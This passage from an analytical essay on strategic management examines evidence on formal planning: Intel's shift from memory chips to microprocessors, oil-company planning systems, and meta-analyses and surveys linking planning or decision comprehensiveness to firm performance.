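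By then Japanese companies were making memory chips better and more cheaply. Lécuyer's *Confronting the Japanese Challenge* (2019) reports that about 75% of the chips on a Japanese production line worked in 1986, fifteen percentage points more than the American average. Intel's share of the memory market had dropped to roughly 1% by 1984. Burgelman's *Intel Corporation (A) The DRAM Decision* (2005), a Stanford teaching case, describes Intel's top managers as still undecided at the end of that year about whether to leave the market.

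Robert Burgelman, who studied the company at length, found that the way its factories allocated production had largely settled the question already. Intel made both kinds of chip on silicon wafers, discs that yield many chips each, and the factories could process only a limited number of wafers a month. The company's rule was to allocate this capacity to earn the largest margin per wafer.

Routine production decisions can move a company out of memory chips without anyone proposing that it leave the business. Suppose a wafer of memory chips brings in $900 and costs $600 to make, while a wafer of microprocessors brings in $2,000 and costs $800. Because the margin is $300 on memory and $1,200 on microprocessors, production planners with room for 1,000 wafers a month fill microprocessor orders first. When those orders are for 400 wafers, memory gets the remaining 600, and when they rise to 700,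 memory gets 300. If a Japanese price cut then lowers the revenue from a memory wafer to $600, its margin disappears, and the planners have no reason to make more memory wafers than they must.

The rule had the most effect when the factories were full. Lécuyer describes surges in demand in 1983 and early 1984 that American chip makers could not meet, so Intel could make more microprocessors only by using wafers that could have gone to memory. Grove later wrote that by the time he and his colleagues decided to leave the memory business, only one of Intel's eight factories still made memory chips.

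The official decision came in 1985. FAB's *From memory to microprocessors* retells Grove's well-known account of it. Grove asked Gordon Moore, Intel's chief executive, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw the two of them out. Moore said the newcomer would take Intel out of memories, and Grove asked why they shouldn't do it themselves. They then moved the company's engineers to microprocessors as well, which the capacity rule had not done.

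Burgelman argues that a company's internal rules select among its projects much as a market selects among companies. *Intraorganizational Ecology of Strategy Making and Organizational Adaptation*, his 1991 article on Intel, distinguishes induced initiatives, which fit the official strategy, from autonomous ones, which start outside it. Intel's first microprocessor came out of an order from a Japanese calculator company and was not part of a corporate plan. The microprocessor business grew because Intel's internal rules rewarded products that made money, including those its leaders cared less about.

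This strategy was emergent, but it is awkward for critics of formal systems because it came from a formal rule. Senior managers had approved the rule, and production planners applied it to figures. It moved Intel in a sensible direction while the leaders' experience and sense of identity held them back. Mintzberg expects strategy to suffer when people rely on numbers from a distance, but here the figures showed the right course on memories before the executives recognized it. The same rule could do harm elsewhere, since a new product with poor early margins might never get enough capacity to improve.

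Other accounts give more credit to Intel's leaders or less to the rule. Rumelt's *Intel's Fall From Grace* treats the exit as a choice by Grove and Robert Noyce, another Intel leader, which the profitable and growing microprocessor business made easier. This fits Burgelman's sequence, because the rule had helped that business grow. A harder objection is that American chip makers in general moved towards logic chips, where foreign competition was weaker, according to research summarized in the Wilson Quarterly's *Semiconductor Jujitsu*. If companies with different internal rules made the same move, competition may have forced it, and the rule may have affected only when Intel made it.

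Leaving the memory business did not rescue Intel by itself. In 1985 Moore and Grove also decided that Intel would be the only manufacturer of its new 386 microprocessor, which broke with the industry's practice of licensing a second supplier and let the company control its prices. Lécuyer argues that earlier accounts neglected manufacturing. Craig Barrett, the new head of production, introduced Japanese methods, and Intel's engineers developed a procedure called "copy exactly", which standardized the factories so that they could increase output quickly. By the early 1990s Intel's factories were as productive as those of its main Japanese rivals. Lécuyer considers this reform necessary for the recovery but not its only cause. Senior managers deliberately chose both the 386 policy and the factory reform, so much of the recovery was intended, and the exit from memory was its most emergent part.

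### Planning in the large oil companies

Until the early 1970s, demand for oil grew steadily and prices hardly moved, so oil companies could forecast with some confidence how many wells, tankers and refineries they would need years ahead. Then prices jumped in 1973 and again in 1979, and collapsed in 1986. Mintzberg's fallacy of predetermination should apply here if it applies anywhere, so one might expect these companies to have given up planning.

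Grant (2003), in *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, found that they had not. He thought both sides of the planning debate had been arguing over caricatures, with little evidence of what companies did. He therefore did detailed case studies of eight of the world's largest oil companies, based mainly on interviews with planning staff and other executives, and compared the companies' planning systems in the 1990s with those of the late 1970s.

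All eight companies still planned on a regular cycle, but they looked fewer years ahead and made less detailed plans. They relied less on single forecasts of oil prices, and some considered several possible futures instead. Headquarters cut their planning staffs and gave more of the work to the managers who ran the businesses. Performance targets became more important as the plans became less detailed. A division that had once agreed a programme of projects with headquarters now agreed to reach a certain return on capital, and had more freedom in how to reach it.

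| | Planning in the 1970s | Planning in the 1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Long, often ten years or more | Shorter, commonly five years or less |
| Content | Detailed forecasts and projects | Broad direction and performance targets |
| Main authors | Central planning staff | Managers of the businesses |
| Main use | Deciding investment in advance | Coordinating the businesses and holding them to targets |

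In a typical year, headquarters issued guidelines with its priorities and some assumptions about the economy. Each business then drafted a plan and discussed it with top management, which might question the assumptions or ask for better results. After the business revised its plan, the company turned the agreed version into budgets and targets. Senior managers reviewed performance against them during the following year.

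Grant called this arrangement planned emergence. Strategies came mostly from the businesses, whose managers were close to their markets, while the planning system set the limits and kept the strategies compatible. The hospital from the earlier examples could work the same way. Its directors might give each department a budget and a target for waiting times, then ask how it would meet them. The orthopaedic surgeons could propose day surgery, and the directors could check that the wards and the nurses' rotas could accommodate it.

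Grant concluded that the planning systems helped the oil companies adapt and respond, but he saw little innovation or analytical sophistication in them. Some of the largest decisions, including acquisitions, were made outside the annual cycle because the companies had to act on opportunities before the next round of planning. This fits Mintzberg's view that formal planning seldom produces new strategies. But Mintzberg had also called a flexible plan an oxymoron, and these companies had plans loose enough for managers to change course within them. The case also conflicts with Ansoff's expectation that careful analysis would become more valuable in turbulent conditions, since the companies responded to turbulence by making their plans less specific.

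It is harder to say whether planned emergence improved the companies' results. All eight planned, so Grant had no non-planners to compare them with. They were also cutting headquarters costs throughout this period, and a company that dismisses half its planners will write shorter plans even if shorter plans are no better. Some of his sources were planning staff, who had reason to describe their reduced role as useful.

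### Successes, hindsight and missing comparisons

One good case can refute a claim that something never happens. Intel's history shows that a company can change its main business before its leaders have decided to, and the oil companies show that planning doesn't always mean following a fixed forecast. Burgelman and Grant also describe the steps involved, so other researchers know what to look for elsewhere.

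Case histories are a poor guide to how often these things happen, because writers choose cases for their interest and usually for their success. Suppose that 900 new companies improvise and 100 plan, and 10% of the improvisers and 20% of the planners become famous. A writer who studies only famous companies will find 90 improvisers and 20 planners, and may well conclude that improvising works better, although the planners were twice as likely to become famous.

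The same bias can affect how a single company's history is told. Mair lists four serious crises at Honda, in 1954, 1966, 1969 and the early 1990s, that strategy writers mostly ignored. Honda was famous for learning from the American market in 1960, but it suffered in the early 1990s partly because it had refused for years to make the sport-utility vehicles and minivans that its American dealers had been requesting since the mid-1980s.

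Hindsight affects the people who tell these stories as well as those who choose them. BCG's analysts knew that Honda had won, which made it easy to see a logical sequence in what it had done. Kawashima was describing events more than twenty years old to a researcher interested in them because they had ended well. Founders may also prefer telling a story of luck and hardship to one about a factory built in advance. Documents from the time are safer evidence, and in this respect Burgelman's account of Intel is stronger than Pascale's of Honda, because Intel's shift in factory capacity was recorded before anyone knew how the company would fare.

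Even with a perfect record of what Honda did, we could not tell what it would have done with a plan. It might have dropped the Super Cub, as Mintzberg supposed, or it might have started selling through bicycle and sporting-goods shops a year earlier, since that had already worked in Japan. The best available evidence would come from comparing Honda with a similar manufacturer that entered the United States at about the same time with a written plan. Pascale, Mintzberg and Goold argued for more than a decade without such a comparison.

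## Surveys of firms and the meta-analyses that pool them

Surveys compare large numbers of firms that plan with firms that do not, a comparison missing from the arguments over Honda. They rarely record where any single strategy came from, but they cover ordinary firms as well as famous ones.

### The typical survey

A researcher usually sends a questionnaire to the chief executives of firms in one industry or region. Each executive might rate ten statements, such as "we set written goals for the next three years", from one to five, and the average rating is the firm's planning score. The same questionnaire often asks about the firm's growth and profits. If 400 executives receive it and 90 reply, the researcher calculates the correlation between planning and performance across those 90 firms. More careful researchers take performance from published accounts and use a regression to control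 for firm size and industry.

Boyd (1991), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: A Meta-Analytic Review*, criticized almost every step of this procedure. Capon, Farley and Hulbert (1994), in *Strategic Planning and Financial Performance: More Evidence*, list his criticisms. Some samples had only 49, 21 or even 14 firms. Chief executives received the questionnaires, but other people probably filled them in. Many researchers measured planning or performance with a single question, and few measured how good the planning was.

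Several studies also compared planning with performance in the same year. A hospital that decides this year to open a ward in three years has already paid for the planning but has earned nothing from the ward. A same-year correlation can therefore reflect earlier plans or reverse causation, and it provides little evidence about the effects of the plan the manager has just described.

Managers' answers about planning can be unreliable too. Managers at 70 of 113 large American manufacturers told interviewers that their firm regularly produced a formal corporate plan, but Capon and colleagues found that several of these firms did not meet the study's definition of a corporate planner.

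### The early reviews

Reviewers in the 1980s and early 1990s disagreed about whether the surveys showed a benefit from formal planning. Pearce, Freeman and Robinson (1987), in *The Tenuous Link between Formal Strategic Planning and Financial Performance*, examined 18 studies, considered the question unresolved and blamed inconsistent methods. Greenley concluded that nobody had shown formal planning to be useful to manufacturers. Armstrong (1991), in *Strategic Planning Improves Manufacturing Performance*, reviewed 28 studies and reached the opposite conclusion. Nine studies of manufacturers favoured formal planning, and none found that it did harm.

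A tally like Armstrong's counts a survey of 14 firms the same as a survey of 500, and it shows whether planners did better but not by how much. Boyd instead pooled the correlations from 29 samples, covering 2,496 organizations in all, and found modest correlations between planning and nine measures of performance.

His samples averaged only 86 organizations, which explains much of why the individual studies disagreed. By convention, a correlation is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that far from zero less than 5% of the time. With 86 organizations, that requires a correlation of about 0.21. If the true correlation were 0.15, roughly seven in ten studies would find no significant correlation, and researchers might well report that planning made no difference.

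Boyd thought his averages understated the true relationship because the measures were so poor. Two of the faults he listed do lower correlations. Single questions contain a lot of random error, and sorting firms into planners and non-planners ignores the differences within each group. If the true correlation is 0.25, random error as large as in the earlier example would lower it to about 0.18. Splitting the planning scale in the middle would then lower it by about a fifth, to 0.14. *Meta-analysis of the corporate planning–organizational performance relationship* (Hamann, Halw and Guenther, 2022) pooled 183 samples and corrected for both faults.

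However, common-source bias and reverse causation can inflate the correlation, so Boyd's conclusion is right only if the random errors outweigh them. Capon and colleagues read the same results and described the overall effect as very weak at best.

In their meta-analysis *Strategic-Planning and Firm Performance*, Miller and Cardinal (1994) used 26 published studies to compare two explanations for why results varied so much. Planning might work better in some circumstances than in others, or researchers might have studied it in different ways. Differences in method explained most of the inconsistency, while circumstances made little difference, including some that earlier writers had considered important. Miller and Cardinal also concluded that planning improves performance, which seemed to settle the matter at the time.

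If the answer depends mostly on the method, we still have to decide which method is right. The relationship between planning and growth was strong in studies that, among other things, allowed for differences between industries, took performance figures from managers and did not require plans to be in writing. Allowing for industry is clearly an improvement. Asking managers may be one too, since they know their firms, but it may also introduce common-source bias. Counting unwritten plans changes the question, because a strong result is then evidence that thinking ahead is associated with growth, which Mintzberg would have accepted, but only weak evidence for formal planning.

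### Studies that nobody published

A researcher who surveys 60 firms and finds no link between planning and performance may not write up the result, and a journal may reject it. In the conference paper *Thirty-Five Years of Strategic Planning and Firm Performance Research*, Shea-Van Fossen, Rothstein and Korn (2006) estimated how much these missing results might matter. They pooled 39 studies, with 74 separate results covering 5,223 firms.

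The reported standardized difference in means between planners and non-planners was 0.257. This is the gap between the two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation of performance (a measure of how widely firms differ). If the two groups are equal in size, a standardized difference of *d* is equivalent to a correlation of *d*/√(*d*² + 4), so 0.257 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.13.

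They then corrected the estimate with a method called trim and fill, which *Publication Bias in Strategic Management Research* (Harrison, Banks and colleagues, 2017) describes. The analyst starts with a funnel plot, which is lopsided if small studies with weak results are missing. The analyst removes the unmatched studies with strong results until the plot is symmetrical and recalculates the average, then puts the removed studies back and adds an invented mirror image of each to stand for a missing study.

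This correction reduced the gap from 0.257 to 0.109, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.05. In the success rates used earlier, planners' lead over non-planners shrinks from 56% against 44% to 53% against 47%. The abstract gives a confidence interval of -0.235 to 0.242, which cannot be quite right because it is centred near zero, not 0.109. A missing zero would explain the error, since an interval from -0.0235 to 0.242 has the correct centre. Both intervals include zero, so the corrected result does not rule out that planners and non-planners perform equally well.

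The corrected figure is also uncertain. A funnel plot can be lopsided because small studies really do differ from large ones. For example, researchers with small samples may study different kinds of firm or measure planning more carefully in interviews. Trim and fill would then remove a real difference. The correction shows that the average is fragile, but 0.109 is not necessarily closer to the truth than 0.257.

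Harrison and colleagues tried to reduce this problem with three methods that make different assumptions. Besides trim and fill, they checked whether the average rises as smaller, less precise studies are added to the largest ones. They also used a selection model, which assumes that journals are less likely to publish weak results and estimates the average without that preference. Across 65 sets of published studies about the causes of firm performance, the average correction was 0.05.

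The 46 published samples in a 2010 meta-analysis of planning in small firms by Brinckmann, Grichnik and Kapsa had an average correlation of 0.11 between planning and performance. Three methods of correcting for publication bias lowered this by only about 0.02 on average. Trim and fill gave 0.09, the largest tenth of the studies averaged 0.09, and a selection model gave 0.08.

Yet in their discussion, Harrison and colleagues warn that findings about strategic planning "may be tainted" by publication bias, and put the average correction at 0.11. This number comes from a second calculation that added five unpublished samples, and it is probably a mistake. The corrections they list make sense only if the starting average was about 0.31, but they report it as 0.11, which is outside their own confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.39. Five unpublished samples with an average of 0.20 could not have raised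 the overall average from 0.11 to 0.31. If the starting average was 0.11, the corrections almost disappear. The unpublished samples also had a higher average than the published ones, the opposite of what publication bias should produce, although five samples are too few to prove much.

### The 2019 meta-analysis

George and colleagues found their 31 studies by searching for articles with "strategic planning" in the title or abstract. Of the 919 articles this returned, 28 had usable figures on performance, and they found three more by following references. A search for that phrase can miss studies of "long-range planning" or "corporate planning", which may be one reason Hamann and colleagues had so many more samples.

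The 87 correlations in these studies averaged 0.229 (95% confidence interval 0.186 to 0.271). Some studies supplied as many as nine correlations, so George and colleagues also ran the analysis with one average per study, which raised the result slightly to 0.255. A correlation of 0.229 is equivalent to a success rate of about 61% for planners and 39% for non-planners, a considerably larger gap than in the 2006 paper.

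Results differed widely between studies: I² was 91.6%, and the true correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.18. If those correlations follow a bell curve around the average of 0.229, about one in ten is below zero. Planning could therefore be correlated with worse performance in some settings, even though the average is clearly positive.

George and colleagues used a meta-regression to look for the sources of these differences. This is a regression in which each observation is a correlation from a study and the explanatory variables are features of the study. The constant, 0.417, is the predicted result for a baseline study, in which private American firms report on both formal planning and how well they achieve their goals. Each coefficient is the predicted change in that result when a study differs from the baseline on one feature.

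Using several sources of data lowers the prediction by 0.164, to 0.253. Measuring financial performance instead of goal achievement lowers it by another 0.141, to about 0.11. Measuring efficiency instead of goal achievement lowers it from 0.253 by 0.357, to about -0.10.

| Measure of performance | Source of data | Calculation | Predicted result | Success rate, planners and non-planners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
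| Goal achievement | Single | 0.417 | 0.417 | 70% and 30% |
| Goal achievement | Several | 0.417 - 0.164 | 0.253 | 62% and 38% |
| Financial performance | Several | 0.417 - 0.164 - 0.141 | 0.112 | 56% and 44% |
| Efficiency | Several | 0.417 - 0.164 - 0.357 | -0.104 | 45% and 55% |

The predicted results are on Fisher's z scale. The largest, 0.417, equals an ordinary correlation of 0.39, and the others hardly change when converted.

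Only the coefficients for several data sources, efficiency and participation were statistically significant. The participation coefficient (-0.129) means that studies of how many people take part in planning found weaker correlations than studies of formality. The coefficient for comprehensiveness was almost zero. The one for financial performance was not significant (confidence interval -0.350 to 0.068), so the figure of 0.11 in the table is a rough estimate. Responsiveness to clients, wider social outcomes and mixed measures of performance did not differ significantly from goal achievement either. The data therefore give little support for the order in which George and colleagues rank the measures between goal achievement at the top and efficiency at the bottom.

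The coefficients for sector and country were also not significant, and George and colleagues conclude that planning benefits public and private organizations, inside and outside the United States. The data are too weak to establish this. The interval for the public sector runs from -0.076 to 0.211, so the correlation in public organizations could be somewhat weaker than in private firms or much stronger. A regression with 12 coefficients and only 31 studies, nine of which used several sources of data, will often miss real differences.

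Even so, the drop from 0.417 to 0.253 is one of the most useful results in this literature. The predicted relationship is nearly 40% smaller when studies use several sources instead of taking all their data from one. Common-source bias would produce this pattern, though studies that use several sources may differ in other ways too. The largest prediction therefore comes from the design most prone to distortion, and it uses the measure that favours organizations with written goals.

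The two tests for publication bias disagreed only narrowly. Begg's test gave a *z*-value of 1.88, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance, while Egger's test was significant at the 0.1% level, so both suggested some asymmetry. George and colleagues accepted that they could not dismiss the problem, though they noted that its effect had been small in other fields. They didn't calculate a corrected average. If correcting for publication bias reduced their result of 0.229 by the same proportion as in the 2006 paper, it would fall to about 0.10. A correction of 0.02, as in the small-firm data, would barely change it.

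### Why counting significant results misleads

The marketing professors Vikas Mittal and Shrihari Sridhar gave a much gloomier summary in a 2021 book on business strategy. According to Rice University's *Executives wildly overestimate financial benefits of strategy planning, research finds*, they collected 717 correlations between planning and financial results from 58 published studies. About 75% were statistically indistinguishable from zero, 21% were positive and 4% were negative. They compared planning to a drug that failed to help patients in 75% of trials and made them worse in another 4%, and asked why any doctor would prescribe it.

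The comparison treats a failure to detect an effect as proof that there is none. Mittal and Sridhar's average correlation with objective financial performance was 0.12, and a correlation that small usually isn't statistically significant in a small sample. The 717 correlations are based on 58,456 data points. If that total counts the sample behind each correlation separately, the average sample is about 82 firms. The table compares their results with those expected if every sample had 82 firms and the true correlation were always the same.

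| Result | Expected if true *r* is 0 | Expected if true *r* is 0.12 | Found by Mittal and Sridhar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly positive | 2.5% | 19% | 21% |
| Not significant | 95% | 81% | 75% |
| Significantly negative | 2.5% | 0.1% | 4% |

If the true correlation between formal planning and performance were 0.12, four in five surveys of 82 firms would fail to find a statistically significant result. Running more surveys of that size would not change that proportion. A single survey would need about 540 firms to have an 80% chance of detecting the correlation. An analysis that pooled ten surveys of 82 firms would have a more than 90% chance of detecting it.

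The proportion of significantly positive results is thus close to what a small, real correlation would produce, and far above the 2.5% expected by chance if there were no correlation. Publication bias may account for some of the excess. The negative results are harder to explain by chance. If the true correlation were 0.12 everywhere, only about one of the 717 results should have been significantly negative, but 29 were. Either planning goes with poor performance in some settings, as the spread in the 2019 analysis also suggests, or many of the 29 came from a few unusual studies, which is plausible because each study contributed about 12 correlations on average.

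Mittal and Sridhar's average is more informative than their count. It almost matches both the 0.11 predicted from the 2019 regression for financial performance with several sources of data and the 0.11 for small firms. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would provide, because the researchers drew on overlapping literatures with similar weaknesses. But supporters and sceptics seem to agree on the rough size of the correlation with financial results, and differ mainly in how they describe it.

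### How much executives expect from planning

Mittal and Sridhar also asked 136 executives, in three surveys, to estimate the correlation between strategy planning and financial performance. The average estimates ranged from 0.60 to 0.74, at least five times the 0.12 that Mittal and Sridhar had found. A correlation of 0.60 would mean, in effect, that 80% of planners succeed and 20% of non-planners do, and a correlation of 0.74 would raise the gap to 87% and 13%.

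Mittal blames confirmation bias and compares executives to investors who remember only the shares that did well. That is plausible, but the surveys did not test it. Some executives may also have been unfamiliar with the scale. Someone who thinks planning is fairly important might choose 0.6 because it is a little above the midpoint between 0 and 1, without realizing that correlations between a management practice and profits are seldom close to that high. Asking how many out of 100 firms that plan do better than the typical firm would have been a fairer test of their beliefs.

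The overestimate still weakens one argument for planning. George and colleagues ask why planning would be so popular if managers saw no benefit in it. Managers may well see a benefit, but they judge its size poorly, so planning's popularity is weak evidence that it works.

It also makes surveys of managers harder to trust. A manager who is convinced that planning leads to success, and who works at a successful company, may infer that the company plans well and answer the questionnaire accordingly. The answers will then partly reflect the manager's belief about planning, even if the manager is honest.

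### Whether the correlation shows an impact

George and colleagues state that strategic planning has a "positive, moderate, and significant impact" on performance, and they encourage managers and policy makers everywhere to adopt it. But their evidence consists of 87 correlations from 31 studies of organizations that chose for themselves whether to plan. Pooling these correlations gives a more precise estimate, but it cannot establish that planning improved performance.

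If a factor such as good management raises both planning and performance, the two will be correlated even if planning itself has no effect. Their correlation will be roughly the product of the factor's correlations with each. In the earlier example, firm size correlated at 0.6 with planning and 0.2 with success, which gave 0.12. Good management could produce the same figure if it correlated at about 0.35 with both. To produce the 0.25 predicted for goal achievement with several data sources, it would have to correlate at 0.5 with both.

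A moderately important factor that nobody measured could therefore easily produce the financial result. The result for goal achievement would require a stronger factor, or several together. Measuring performance from audited accounts doesn't remove the problem, because a well-managed firm will have good financial results whether or not its planning contributed to them.

Planning may still have an effect, and reverse causation could even make it look less useful than it is. The meta-analyses can't separate these possibilities. George and colleagues more or less concede this limit in their closing advice to researchers, which asks for experiments and other designs that would support causal conclusions.

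One design they suggest is a difference-in-differences analysis of government reforms. Suppose a law requires one group of agencies to start planning and leaves a similar group alone. If the planning group goes from meeting 60% of its targets to 68%, and the other group goes from 60% to 65%, the estimated effect is the difference between their gains, or three percentage points. This removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as size, provided they would have improved equally without the law. The result would support a claim of "impact" far better than a correlation does, although agencies that planned only to satisfy the law might gain less than willing planners.

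### Whether the critics lack evidence

George and colleagues also write that the criticisms of strategic planning "seem to lack empirical grounding". They are right about the most sweeping criticism, that formal planning generally damages organizations. If it did, a clearly positive average would be surprising, and defenders of the criticism would have to argue that bias or selection conceals the harm. The critics have also produced few systematic comparisons of their own and have relied heavily on cases such as Honda.

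But the regression did not test narrower claims, such as the complexity theorists' view that planning suits only routine organizations. George and colleagues call this view unsupported, yet they had no variable for an organization's size, how routine its work was or how quickly its surroundings changed. They recommend research on several such conditions. They suggest, for instance, that large organizations might gain more because they have more resources for planning, and that a complicated environment with many interested parties might make planning harder. They also found no studies of planning by groups of organizations that work together.

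Evidence on the alternative to planning is also thin. *Culture, Strategy Formulation, and Firm Performance* pooled 54 results from 43 studies and separated formal, analytical methods of making strategy from informal, emergent ones. Analytical methods had a significantly stronger relationship with performance. This challenges Mintzberg more directly than an average for planning alone, because it compares the approach he preferred with the one he criticized.

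The same analysis also partly supports him. Emergent methods were positively related to performance too, as one would expect if thinking about strategy helps whether or not it follows a procedure. The advantage of analytical methods appeared mainly on non-financial measures and in countries whose cultures are long-term oriented, uncomfortable with uncertainty or strongly hierarchical. On financial measures, and in countries with the opposite traits, emergent methods did about as well.

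The researchers also found no empirical evidence on how intuitive strategic decisions affect firm performance. The few articles they found on mental shortcuts and personal biases mostly examined managers' decisions rather than the firm's results.

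## Whether planning helps more when the environment is uncertain

The pooled correlations between planning and performance average over wide differences between settings. Some of these differences might be explained by environmental uncertainty, which is how fast and unpredictably an organization's markets, technology and rules change. Ansoff expected analysis to be most valuable where change was fast, whereas Mintzberg expected formal planning to fail there.

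Much of the research on this question concerns the comprehensiveness of strategic decisions, meaning how systematically top managers gather and analyse information before deciding. Some researchers call this rationality. A company can analyse one acquisition exhaustively without having an annual plan, so these studies bear only indirectly on formal planning.

### Two opposed predictions

Forbes (2007), in *Reconsidering the Strategic Implications of Decision Comprehensiveness*, describes two arguments that researchers have treated as rivals. The first is that analysis is worth more in unstable conditions, because managers in a stable industry already know from experience what works, while those in a turbulent one need a lot of information to judge, for example, whether a new opportunity will last. The second is that analysis works best in stable conditions, because managers can identify the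 variables that matter and learn how they affect the firm. In an unstable industry, opportunities and threats keep changing, new information contradicts old, and delay does more damage.

Both arguments could be right, since one is about how much managers still have to learn and the other is about how long their knowledge stays useful. Suppose a hospital must choose between two new wards, only one of which will suit later demand. If conditions change before the ward opens, either choice has a 50% chance of being correct. If conditions hold, analysis gives the managers an 80% chance of choosing correctly. Analysis then raises their overall chance of choosing correctly by (0.80 - *b*)(1 - *q*), where *b* is their chance without analysis if conditions hold, and *q* is the probability that conditions change. The last column of the table shows this gain minus five percentage points for staff time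 and delay.

| Environment | *b* | *q* | Gain from analysis | Gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 75% | 10% | 4.5 points | -0.5 points |
| Unstable | 50% | 30% | 21 points | 16 points |
| Very unstable | 50% | 90% | 3 points | -2 points |

These figures are invented, but they show how analysis could help most at an intermediate level of instability. A researcher would side with Ansoff after comparing the stable hospital with the unstable one, but with Mintzberg after comparing the unstable hospital with the very unstable one.

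### Fredrickson's two industries

The early evidence favoured Mintzberg. In 1984 James Fredrickson and Terence Mitchell published a study of forest-products firms, whose environment they considered unstable, and Fredrickson published a companion study of paint manufacturers, whose environment he considered stable. Executives read about a strategic problem that a firm in their industry might face, then answered questions about how thoroughly their own firm would deal with it. The more thorough firms performed better in the paint industry and worse in forest products.

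Fredrickson and Iaquinto (1989), in *Inertia and Creeping Rationality in Strategic Decision Processes*, gave the questionnaires again in 1986 to 45 firms in the two industries. The firms' comprehensiveness had changed only modestly, and both relationships held for the years after the original studies. This makes it less likely that the 1984 results were a fluke of one year's profits, but it does little to rule out selection, because a firm that stays equally comprehensive for years may also keep whatever other traits affect its performance. Known traits of this kind include size and executive tenure. Firms became more comprehensive as both increased, which Fredrickson and Iaquinto called creeping rationality.

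The main weakness is that the 45 firms came from only two industries, so the study compares only two environments. Forest products and paint differ in more than stability, such as in how far a firm can distinguish its product from its competitors', and any of these differences could have reversed the relationship. The samples were also small. If the 45 firms were split evenly between the industries, a correlation in either one would have to exceed about 0.42 to be statistically significant.

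### Surveys that favoured analysis in unstable industries

Most later surveys covered several industries, and most of them found the opposite pattern. Forbes tabulates nine studies published between 1993 and 2004, six of them surveys that tested whether the environment made a difference.

| Sample | How comprehensiveness was related to results |
|---|---|
| 79 business units | Higher profitability in more turbulent environments but not in less turbulent ones |
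| 101 manufacturers | Better performance in highly dynamic environments only |
| 52 decisions at 24 manufacturers | More effective decisions, with no evidence that instability strengthened the link |
| 62 manufacturers | Higher returns in environments that were both dynamic and munificent |
| 228 new manufacturing ventures | Better performance, especially where executives perceived more uncertainty |
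| 373 new high-technology ventures | Better new-product results when demand seemed uncertain, worse when technology did |

*Rationality in Strategic Decision Processes, Environmental Dynamism and Firm Performance* (Priem, Rasheed and Kotulic, 1995) tested the competing theories with a survey of 101 manufacturers. The survey relied on managers' own ratings of how dynamic their environment was. These ratings may be biased, since a manager who studies the market closely may notice more change in it than one who doesn't.

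Goll and Rasheed (1997) studied the 62 manufacturers in *Rational Decision-Making and Firm Performance*. They avoided this bias by measuring dynamism from archival data, and measured performance as return on assets and return on sales. Across the whole sample, rationality had no significant relationship with either measure. It was strongly associated with performance only in environments that were both dynamic and munificent (having enough resources to support growth). A firm in a growing market has time for analysis and several good options to compare, while one in a shrinking market may have neither. However, if half the firms were in dynamic environments and half in munificent ones, and the two were unrelated, only about 15 of the 62 would have been in environments that were both.

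The surveys of business units and of 101 manufacturers both found that comprehensiveness helps in turbulent conditions and makes no difference in calm ones. The finding for calm conditions contradicts Fredrickson's result for paint makers. It is also odd, because analysis should be easiest when little is changing. One possible reason, suggested by the hospital example, is that managers in calm conditions know nearly as much without formal analysis as with it, which would make the analysis barely worth the effort.

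There is also evidence against analysis in unstable conditions. *Environmental Dynamism and Strategic Decision-Making Rationality* (Hough and White, 2003) used a simulation in which 54 executive teams made 400 decisions, and found no general relationship between rationality and decision quality. In the last survey in the table, Atuahene-Gima and Li found that comprehensiveness was associated with worse results when managers thought technology was uncertain. A new venture can learn about demand by asking customers, but there may be nobody who knows yet which technology will work.

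Samba, Papadakis and colleagues (2021) pooled the studies in *Method in the Madness?*, a meta-analysis of decision comprehensiveness, but this did not end the disagreement. In *Decision Comprehensiveness and the Outcomes of Firms*, Miller and McKee (2021) called the meta-analysis generally well conducted but disputed some of its conclusions.

### Fast decisions at eight computer firms

Surveys measure how much analysis managers do but seldom what they analyse. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (Eisenhardt, 1989) examined what managers analysed at eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees in 1984 and 1985, when IBM had entered the industry and the technology was changing quickly. Eisenhardt's team interviewed every member of top management, asked about dates and events instead of opinions, and timed ten major decisions, such as whether to develop a new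 product or form an alliance.

Four firms made these decisions in four months or less, and the other four took six to 18 months. Eisenhardt reports averages of 2.8 and 14 months, but the ten durations she lists average 2.4 and 12 months. Either way, the slow firms took five times as long on average.

The fast teams often used more information than the slow ones, although Fredrickson and Mitchell's reasoning implies that they saved time by analysing less. They watched bookings, cash, inventory, engineering milestones and competitors' moves daily or weekly, and held an average of 2.5 regular meetings a week to review operations, compared with one at the slow firms. The fast teams did not rely on forecasts. At one slow firm, which Eisenhardt calls Omicron, executives spent about six months forecasting technical trends. They took a year to decide whether to change strategy and another six months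 to decide what the new one should be.

Fast teams also considered several options at once, though they analysed each one quickly. Executives at one firm, Zap, expected to run short of cash, so they negotiated with several possible alliance partners while arranging bank credit and preparing to sell shares to the public. When their preferred partner withdrew, the president made a deal with the next one. Presidential, a slow firm, spent nine months on a single product option. When that collapsed, its executives had no alternative ready and took another five months to find one.

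The fast firms did plan, connecting each strategic decision to budgets, schedules and other decisions. Triumph's executives chose a new strategy and a new product, scheduled three product releases and rewrote the whole firm's budget in six weeks. They also prepared for the worst outcome, a practice one of them called "knowing your way out of each decision". But their documents were brief. Executives at Promise, another fast firm, summarized their strategy in three pages. Eisenhardt concluded that such teams were comprehensive in some respects and not in others. A questionnaire that gives each firm a single score for comprehensiveness would miss this difference.

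All four fast firms grew strongly after the study. Among the slow ones, Neutron went bankrupt, Presidential's sales fell by 30%, and Alpha's stagnated. Omicron recovered after it hired a new chief executive, who made faster decisions but also changed other things. But the groups differed in more than speed. Promise was a new venture with $1 million in sales, so its 500% growth is hard to compare with the results of a firm selling $50 million worth of computers. Executives at failing firms may also be quick to blame indecision.

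Eisenhardt called the evidence on performance "tenuous". She derived her explanations from the same eight firms she used to illustrate them, so her study did not test the explanations on other firms. Rudd, Elbanna and colleagues (2020), in the *European Management Review*, wrote that evidence was still scarce on how the consequences of fast decisions vary across environments.

Her study partly supports each side of the planning debate. The fast teams seem to have responded sooner because they constantly monitored data, as Ansoff expected. The executives who relied on forecasts were slow, which fits Mintzberg's distrust of forecasts.

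### Formal planning systems in unstable industries

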